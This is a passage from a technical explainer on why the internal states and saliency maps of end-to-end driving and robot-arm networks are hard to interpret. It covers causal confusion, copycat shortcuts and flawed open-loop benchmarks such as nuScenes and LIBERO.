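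Behaviour sometimes fixes much more. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two networks give the same output scores for every input, an invertible matrix converts the last hidden layer of one into that of the other. The two layers then hold the same information in different mixtures. The proof assumes that both layers have d dimensions, that the activations span all of them, and that the final weight matrix has rank d, which requires at least d outputs. A language model can meet this condition because it outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A controller that outputs six path points produces only twelve numbers. If its last hidden layer has 512 units, equal outputs fix only twelve combinations of the activations and leave 500 directions undetermined.

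In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues tested how much the middle states of trained policies differ. They cut policies for CarRacing, a simple driving game, after the image-processing layers and joined the front of one to the back of another that had started from different random weights. Even when both policies had learned the same version of the game, the combination averaged only 175 points, with a standard deviation of 304. They then used matching frames to fit an affine map (a matrix plus a fixed offset) between the two middle states. This raised the average to 822, which they describe as comparable to intact policies.

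The two halves had evidently learned much the same information in different coordinates. This was less clear in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the map raised the score from −413 to 19 but an intact policy averaged 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small mismatches are enough to cause a crash there. For robots on a reaching task, *Policy Stitching* (2023) reports that the middle states of separately trained policies differed by roughly a rotation or reflection. So an engineer who had worked out what each unit responded to might have to start again after retraining from new random weights.

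### A braking margin that hides the fault

An invertible T rearranges information without losing any. Joint training also allows the network to discard information that the action does not depend on, which makes diagnosis harder than rearrangement does.

Suppose an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second, and it can brake at b = 8 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, stopping takes v²/(2b) = 400/16 = 25 metres. The margin is the distance d minus this stopping distance:

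m = d − v²/(2b) = 40 − 25 = 15 metres

If the car should brake hard only when the margin m reaches zero, g needs only m as input. An f that outputs just m therefore has the same loss as one that outputs distance and speed.

Suppose the car brakes hard in this scene, with 15 metres to spare. The network may have underestimated the distance as 25 metres, which makes the margin 25 − 25 = 0. Or it may have estimated the distance correctly but overestimated the speed as 25.3 metres per second. Stopping would then take 25.3²/16 = 40 metres, and the margin is again zero.

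| Case | Distance in a modular log | Speed in a modular log | Middle state of a margin-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 40 m | 20 m/s | 15 m |
| Distance misread | 25 m | 20 m/s | 0 m |
| Speed misread | 40 m | 25.3 m/s | 0 m |

Investigators can easily tell the two faults apart from the modular log. In the margin-only network, the middle state and everything g computes from it are the same for both faults, so no analysis of these activations can separate them. Investigators would have to search the earlier layers of f, which might represent distance and speed separately. But f may also have learned to compute the margin directly from image patterns, without computing distance or speed.

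The recorded inputs help in some cases. A speedometer reading of 25.3 would appear in the log, but if the network had estimated the speed from successive camera frames, there would be no such number to check.

The same ambiguity arises with the more dangerous error of failing to brake. If the obstacle is 25 metres away and the car should brake now, misreading either the distance as 40 metres or the speed as 12.6 metres per second gives a margin of about 15 metres, so the car doesn't brake.

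Some designers deliberately leave the meaning of the internal state unspecified. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a learned internal state. The paper specifies that this state need not match the true state of the game or satisfy "any other constraints on the semantics of state". It only has to support useful predictions, for example about which moves to make and how well the game will go.

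### More features than dimensions

A layer may also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a pedestrian. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap.

Take a layer with two units and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

- pedestrian: (1, 0)
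- traffic cone: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tram: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features in the scene. To read one feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

| Scene | Activations | Pedestrian reading | Cone reading | Tram reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
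| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cone | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and tram | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty street | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. When a pedestrian stands beside a tram, each reading falls by half, so a planner that brakes for pedestrian readings above 0.6 would not brake. When all three features are present, the activations match those for an empty street. Looking at single units does not help much either, because a value of −0.5 on the first unit could come from a cone or a tram. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

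Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as a pentagon. Overlap causes little interference when features seldom occur together, and larger layers have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

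If it does carry over to driving, rare features are the most likely to overlap in the network's internal state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. A child running into the road is safety-critical but rare in recordings of human driving. Behaviour cloning averages the loss over those recordings, so unless engineers give such frames extra weight, the network may learn to represent the child in superposition, like other rare features, despite its importance to safety.

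Superposition makes the earlier problem harder to undo. A single matrix can restore two quantities that T has mixed across two units, but no matrix can restore three features from two numbers. Investigators must assume that few features are active at once and search for the combination that fits. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, state when this search has one answer. At most k features may be active, the smallest set of feature directions in which one is a linear combination of the others must have more than 2k members, and the layer must have enough units for everything the training labels depend on. In the example above, that smallest set has three members, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2, and a busy street has far more than one relevant feature.

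Zhou and Klindt also prove that when a layer has fewer units than the labels require, the best solution is generally non-linear. A feature might then have no fixed direction to find, which is less hopeful than the account given by Elhage and colleagues.

### What the impossibility and training results assume

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that a network will learn a disentangled representation, as researchers often hope it will. In a disentangled representation, changing one of the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's position or colour, changes only one entry.

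Suppose images are generated from two independent factors, u and v, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent, with the same distribution. Any process that generates images from the first pair can be rewritten to generate the same images, with the same probabilities, from the second. A representation that separates one pair necessarily mixes the other, and it is impossible to tell from the images alone which pair generated them. Locatello and colleagues prove that such a mixed alternative exists for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, assuming that the learner has only the images and that nothing about the model or the data favours one description.

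They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random starting weights and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

The theorem does not apply directly to a driving network, because the network has the expert's action as a label for every frame. But these labels describe only the output, and one action can fit many combinations of distance and speed, as the braking example shows. Action labels therefore don't remove the ambiguity by themselves.

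Two papers from 2017 address a different difficulty, whether joint training finds a good solution at all. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to take k small images, each showing one line, and output the product of their labels. An image's label was +1 if its line sloped upwards and −1 if it sloped downwards. The network learned quickly with an extra loss on the individual labels. With a loss on the final product only, it learned for k = 1 and 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even with eight times as many training steps.

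The team attributes this failure to the gradient, which carries almost no information about the correct labelling rule. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear rule for labelling each image. Ignoring constants, it limits the useful signal to (√(k log d / d))ᵏ, where k is the number of images and d is the number of pixels in each. For three images of 784 pixels, that is about 0.004. Multiplying signs is unusually hard for gradient methods, and most driving decisions are probably not like it.

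The theorem is about learning speed, but the experiment also shows how an internal state can lack a fixed meaning. For k = 2, a network can label every upward line −1 and every downward line +1, or the reverse, and get every product right, because flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the network's answers which convention it uses, even if they are all correct.

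Glasmachers obtained similar breakdowns by stacking small modules, each of which had to copy one of ten symbols through four hidden units. Training took roughly ten times longer with each added module, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after 100 million passes through the data. In another test, one module predicted the results of moves on a grid and another chose the moves. Trained together, both learned in only 47 of 100 runs, though each learned without trouble when the other was already in place. Glasmachers calls the work a position paper with somewhat contrived tasks, and says his central claim, that end-to-end training will not be enough on its own for complex systems, "necessarily remains unproven". Large driving networks have since trained successfully, though some, including UniAD, first train the perception layers on their own targets, in line with both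 papers' arguments.

### When meaning arises without a guarantee

None of these results shows that a trained controller's activations are meaningless. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the separated factors rather than mixtures of them.

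A controller that makes many different decisions can discard less information. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a network that receives noisy measurements of D hidden factors and makes several yes-or-no decisions about them. Each decision depends on which side of a straight boundary the factors fall. If the network outputs the correct probabilities for at least D decisions, and the boundaries face in enough different directions, its internal state must contain an estimate of every factor. This is because, with noisy measurements, the probability of a "yes" depends on how far the factors lie from the boundary, and enough of these distances determine an estimate of each factor.

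The braking example fails this condition because it has two factors and only one decision. If the network must also decide whether to slow down for a limit of 15 metres per second, the margin is no longer enough. A network that encodes a margin of 15 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second also encodes the distance, which is the margin plus the 25 metres needed to stop, or 40 metres. A planned path depends on the surroundings in many ways, so a real controller probably encodes much more than a margin. But the theorem assumes correct probabilities and simple boundaries. Also, finding an estimate of distance in the activations does not show that the car used it to brake.

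Single units can also correspond to single factors. Zhou and Klindt prove this for a layer with exactly as many units as factors, no negative activations, and a preference for small activations. They also assume that the label produces the factors, as when a person decides on a digit and then draws it. In driving data, the label is the action, which is a response to the scene, and nobody knows how many factors a street contains.

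Whether a particular controller represents distance and speed separately therefore has to be tested, and researchers have begun to do so by measuring how driving networks mix their inputs. Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many directions in activation space respond to a single concept more cleanly than individual units do, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added a training target to MuZero so that its internal states could be turned back into pictures of the game. The states were still not always accurate, yet the program played at a superhuman level.

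A network can also make good driving decisions from internal states that do not match their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car that learns to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. It can stop correctly every time even if its "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians. The error matters once the rule changes, for example to let the car pass a red light in an emergency when nobody is on the road. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) tested a network combined with logical rules on driving scenes. When trained without labels for the concepts, the network made accurate decisions from poorly learned concepts. Adding the labels made the concepts much more accurate and the decisions slightly less accurate.

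## How a network can act correctly for the wrong reason

A driving network can brake at the right moment without responding to the hazard. In behaviour cloning, a network can lower its loss by using any part of the input that helps predict the expert's action, whether or not the expert was reacting to it. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it. Such a policy can do well on recorded drives but fail once it controls the car, because its own actions may break the link between the cue and the right action.

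### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an example in which a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Engineers train one network on the full images and another on images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the one trained on masked images drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

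Suppose a network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera can see a light that turns on when the car brakes. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian for two seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the light is off in the first of the 20 frames and on in the other 19. A network that brakes whenever the light is on therefore matches the driver in 19 of the 20 frames. The light is probably also easier to learn than pedestrians are, because it looks the same every time, while they differ in size, clothing and position. When the network drives, its own braking controls the light. The light is off when a pedestrian steps out, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off.

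Training on recordings estimates p(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A when the observation is X. A policy that acts on its own needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of A if someone set X from outside. In the recording, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. But if a mechanic switched the light on by hand, the driver would carry on as before, so p(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get p(A | do(X)) right only by identifying which parts of the observation cause the expert's actions.

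"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether seeing an expert's previous action makes a policy worse at imitating that expert. The tests used MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. One version of each policy received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit in a corner of the game picture. The other version received random noise instead of the number, or the picture without the digit. Both versions used the same network and demonstrations, and every policy reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. Yet the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the version with the digit predicted the held-back actions better but played worse.

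The team had planted those cues, but it also cites a driving experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Policies given the car's past positions predicted held-back driving better than policies without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. Yet they covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the results varied so much that the ranges overlap.

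### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) traces many of these failures to one cue, the expert's previous action. A driving policy needs more than one frame to judge how fast other vehicles are moving. But two successive frames also show how the car itself has just moved, which reveals what the driver was doing. Drivers mostly continue what they were doing a tenth of a second earlier, so repeating that action is nearly always correct.

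Suppose a recording shows a car standing at a red light for 300 frames and then driving for 300. The only actions are "brake" and "accelerate". The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only on frame 301, when the light has changed and the driver accelerates, so it is 99.8 per cent accurate. A network that responds to the traffic light but misreads it on 12 scattered frames is only 98 per cent accurate, so an open-loop test ranks it lower.

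When the copying rule controls the car in closed loop, the car never pulls away. In the recording, the human driver accelerates on frame 301, so the last action is "accelerate" from frame 302 onwards and the rule is correct again. In closed loop, the last action is the rule's own, so after braking on frame 300 it brakes on every later frame. The network that misreads some frames pulls away as soon as it reads the green light correctly. The copying rule would still not move the car if the camera filmed at 20 frames a second, although its error rate would halve to one in 1,200.

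To test whether trained policies were copying their previous actions, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each policy two successive observations. They then trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. On the humanoid, the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. Some clones of a running robot never began to move, and a walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended.

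Withholding past actions from the input doesn't stop a network from copying them. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that networks commonly recover them from the sequence of images. Validation on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the copying, because those recordings contain the same long runs of repeated actions. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the case that matters most for safety, in which a pedestrian appears and the copying policy brakes late or not at all.

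### Removing a misleading cue

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose trying out different sets of cues. If the observation consists of n separate factors, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets. They train a single network with random factors masked and tell it which ones are masked, so that it learns a policy for every set. They then let some of these policies act, record the total reward of each, and use linear regression to estimate which factors help. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most.

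On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the method identified the right causes. For Atari, a separate network first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 factors. In Pong, the method kept the factors for the ball and paddles and discarded those for the digit. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

The method depends on having separate factors, which end-to-end training does not guarantee. When the team mixed MountainCar's three input values with a fixed random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. Trial runs also require letting untested policies act, which is far riskier with a car than in Pong. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for rewards or expert answers by varying the state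 in which each demonstration starts, but tests this only on two simple simulated systems.

Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's activations, and train the policy to make that prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs, because the next action is usually the same. They therefore also give the second network the correct next action, so the policy loses only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. This improved results on a range of tasks, but engineers have to know in advance which cue is misleading, in this case the previous action.

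In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a driving planner a module that uses a stored dictionary of typical driving contexts to correct for the influence of context on the plan. They report better robustness when they deliberately bias the data or add noise. Their method requires retraining the planner, so it cannot show what an existing planner relies on.

### Driving scores without cameras

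In 2023, two teams found that the usual test for end-to-end driving rewarded a similar shortcut. The test was open-loop, meaning that it compared planned paths with recorded human driving, and used nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or lidar input. Its input was 21 numbers encoding the car's recent path, velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. Its planned path differed from the human's by 0.29 metres on average, against 0.37 for VAD, a camera-based system, and 1.03 for UniAD. Its collision rate was slightly worse than VAD's, at 0.19 per cent against 0.14, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called the network an "impractical toy" that could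 not drive on a real road.

The recent path had come from the human driver, which may have given that network an unfair advantage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it and kept the command and the ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and turning. The error was still only 0.35 metres. They attribute this largely to the data, 73.9 per cent of which shows the car driving straight ahead. They then altered the inputs to VAD, which uses both cameras and ego status:

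| Input to VAD | Average path error | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the kerb | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects, yet its path error rose by only nine centimetres. A false speed ruined the plan even when the images were intact. Speed is a reasonable input, since a car moving at 10 metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds. The concern is that VAD largely relied on speed instead of the view of the road. The cameras still helped, since the collision rate and the kerb rate each rose by at least half without them.

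Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure because the usual scores hardly penalised a path that left the road. Using it, they found that UniAD's step for moving its path away from occupied areas raised the kerb rate from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. When they trained their own planner to map the road as well, its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres but its kerb rate fell from 4.26 to 2.60 per cent, so a designer who looked only at path error would have removed the mapping task.

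*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing as quick and useful, and attributes its problems to the choice of scenes and metrics. Later benchmarks changed both. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a constant-velocity rule can handle, and scores each plan in a short simulation for collisions, staying on the road and progress. Bench2Drive runs 220 routes in closed loop, covering 44 kinds of interaction with other traffic, and Zhai and colleagues' network completes none of the routes.

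### Harder tests and remembered streets

A planner can still score high on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) started with DrivoR, a planner that compresses its camera images into a set of vectors. They stored the vectors from the training drives with the location where the car recorded each one. They then retrained the planner to use up to ten of these memories, recorded within 20 metres of the car's current position, instead of live images. The memories can show a junction or a street that is usually crowded, but not a pedestrian who is there now.

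| Test | Live cameras | Memories only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM (first version), score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, closed-loop score | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with added road users, score | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

A NAVSIM plan covers only four seconds and starts from the recorded car's speed and acceleration. If the human driver had begun to brake for a red light, the planner receives that deceleration and gets the crosswalk ahead from its memory. It can then stop correctly at a light it cannot detect. On Bench2Drive, every scenario starts with the car standing still, so the planner can't use the starting speed as a clue. In RealEngine, which builds its simulations from real scenes, the memory-based planner did worst when the simulator inserted road users who were not in the recording.

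The memory test shows that a NAVSIM score of 91 is no evidence that a planner responds to other road users. It does not show that DrivoR ignores traffic, because Löwens and colleagues trained a separate planner for the test. DrivoR's clear lead in closed loop suggests that it does use its cameras to respond to traffic. To check whether DrivoR had memorised the test streets, the team also trained it without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. Its score rose slightly.

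Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested what the trained planner SparseDrive relies on by removing one detected road user at a time from its input and recording how far the planned path moved. They used a fixed rule to label each road user as relevant or irrelevant, depending on whether it could physically affect the car. The rule considered the road user's class, its distance from the car's route and the time to a possible collision. On average, relevant road users moved the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant one moved it as far as a relevant one did. Suppressing these irrelevant road users changed the nuScenes scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in the scores. The rule itself might label a parked van as irrelevant when a careful driver would slow down in case someone was behind it.

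*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that the better closed-loop results of planners built on vision-language models could come either from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language they use, and that standard driving metrics cannot distinguish between the two.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

VLAs have a similar problem on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 with larger changes.

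One instruction was for a robot arm to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When researchers replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. The arm also moved almost exactly as before when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, while π0.5 continued to succeed up to about 0.4. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time after such moves, and the other two never did. The paper is less clear about reworded instructions, since its introduction reports that the models are severely sensitive to them, but its results describe apparent stability.

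Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of them:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
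| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The large drops in success when the camera is moved are not clear evidence of causal confusion, because a policy could find the right object in the picture and still send the hand to the wrong place if the relation between picture and movement has changed. The language results are stronger evidence. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but this doesn't show that it understood the new wording, since its success on one group of tasks barely changed when they gave it no instruction at all. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell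 almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. If each training scene is paired with only one task, the policy can predict the right movement from the scene without using the instruction.

The models depended on vision, since success fell to nearly zero when the team blacked out every camera. When the team blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time.

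Newer policies perform better under some of these changes. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tests a policy that describes movements relative to a local frame instead of fixed world coordinates. It reports 69.7 per cent with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent with a changed starting pose. The best results among the ten models in the 2025 test were 66.4 and 50.3 per cent. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy against its own success in the unaltered scene, which makes it easier to compare policies whose success rates there differ.

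### What tests of behaviour can establish

Suppose every pedestrian in a set of recordings crosses at painted stripes. One network learns to brake for any person in the road, and another learns to brake only for a person on stripes. Both produce the same path on every recorded drive, and more recordings of the same kind would reveal no difference between them. Their behavior would differ only when someone crosses elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

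Closed-loop tests readily expose reliance on cues that the policy's own actions disturb, such as the brake light or the previous action. They would expose the reliance on stripes only if a test route included someone crossing where there are no stripes. A policy can also pass for the wrong reason. The planner that drove from memory completed all five Bench2Drive routes in which another car merges from a slip road, because it had learned always to slow down there. A crash does not show which cue misled the policy.

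Changing the input is a more specific test. If engineers erased the stripes from an image but left the person, and the network no longer braked, they would know that it had depended on the stripes. A large change, such as blanking the whole image, is harder to interpret because the training data included nothing like it, and the network may fail for that reason alone. An unchanged result is also ambiguous, as the reworded instructions showed.

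A network may also rely on several cues for the same thing. If engineers hid the dashboard light, the picture would still tilt as the front of the car dipped under braking, and a network that used both cues might behave as before. Engineers would have to remove both cues at once to discover that the network relied on them. Testing 30 possible cues in every combination would take more than a billion runs, and would still miss any cue that nobody had thought to include.

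## What heat maps and attention maps can and cannot show

Engineers cannot test every cue that a driving network might rely on, so they must choose which to test first. A heat map, or saliency map, can help by colouring each part of the camera image according to how strongly it seems to affect the network's output. Because the map covers the whole image, it can point to a cue that nobody had thought of.

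### Gradients, variants and attention weights

The simplest heat map uses the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. If S(x) is the steering output for image x, the map's value at pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the steering would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Many displays drop the sign, so they show how strongly a pixel affects the steering but not in which direction.

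Gradients can miss an important region. Suppose a network's braking output equals the brightness of one patch up to a brightness of 1, then stays at 1. If the patch has a brightness of 3, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the patch causes all of the braking. Integrated gradients, a common variant, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. With a black baseline, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the brightness difference of 3 gives 1, which is the whole braking output.

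Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several other variants:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.
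- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

Other methods blur or mask one patch at a time and record how much the output changes.

A transformer's attention weights can be displayed as a heat map, but an image patch's weight is not the same as its effect on the output. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) notes that researchers display these weights for driving networks such as TransFuser and InterFuser to show which parts of the input were most influential. An attention layer gives each patch a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of vectors computed from the patches. Suppose patch A has a weight of 0.9 and patch B has 0.1, while later layers turn A's vector into 0.1 units of braking and B's into 5. A then contributes 0.09 units and B contributes 0.5. In deeper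 layers, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch showing a pedestrian may have little to do with the pedestrian.

Even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network recognised there or what it expected to happen next. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) raises the same objection and adds that maps highlight only the most prominent of the several factors behind a driving decision. Motzkus and Bernhard instead compute maps for individual features found inside the network.

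### NVIDIA's test of PilotNet

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to make heat maps for PilotNet without using gradients. Each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers produces many feature maps, grids of activations that roughly follow the image's layout. The method averages the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, and multiplies the two. It repeats this down to the image, so a pixel is bright only if the activations at its location are high in every layer.

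The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower parts of cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though the team believed the training data included no vehicles of that kind. They did not highlight a crosswalk line running across the road.

To check that these regions controlled the steering, the team shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways in 200 images, then only the background, then the whole image. Shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

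This is better evidence than a plausible picture, but the test was lenient. The team first expanded every highlighted region by 30 pixels. Early versions of PilotNet received images only 65 pixels high, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*. If the team expanded the regions at that resolution, a single bright pixel could have covered almost the full height of the image. The team also did not compare the highlighted regions with other regions of the same size. The map also leaves out PilotNet's last three layers, which turn features into a steering command, so it could highlight parked cars even if they had no effect on that command.

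A later fault in PilotNet shows that a network can depend on something that is hard to notice in a heat map. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet kept improving in simulation but became less stable on the road. The simulator warped recorded video to show the view from slightly different positions, which left small distortions. The networks had learned to steer in ways that reduced these distortions, which brought the simulated car back to the human driver's path. The team became suspicious when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes wherever the human driver had changed lanes.

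*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* lists heat maps among the team's tools for finding hidden bugs, but does not mention them in its account of this discovery. Some of the distortions were too subtle for people to see. If one fell on a lane line, a heat map that highlighted the line would have looked correct.

The team measured the problem by driving the same parkway near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge, and testing each network in simulations made from both drives. A network that follows the road should take the same position in the lane each time. If the human drove one metre off centre and the network drove half a metre off centre on the same side, it scored 50 per cent for copying. Many networks scored above 50 per cent, but they scored below 5 per cent after the team retrained them on lane centres marked by people.

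### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the input, and made new maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

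Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the team randomised the weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the map's values soon became unrelated to the original signs. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

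Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Such maps could be especially misleading in driving. Lane lines, kerbs and vehicles all have strong edges, so a map that only traced edges would look like evidence of sensible driving.

The randomisation test may be too harsh on some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. But passing either test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that a person will interpret it correctly.

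### Claims about game-playing agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had interpreted heat maps of game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims it found in 11 papers, only three had further experimental support. None of the nine claims based on attention maps had any.

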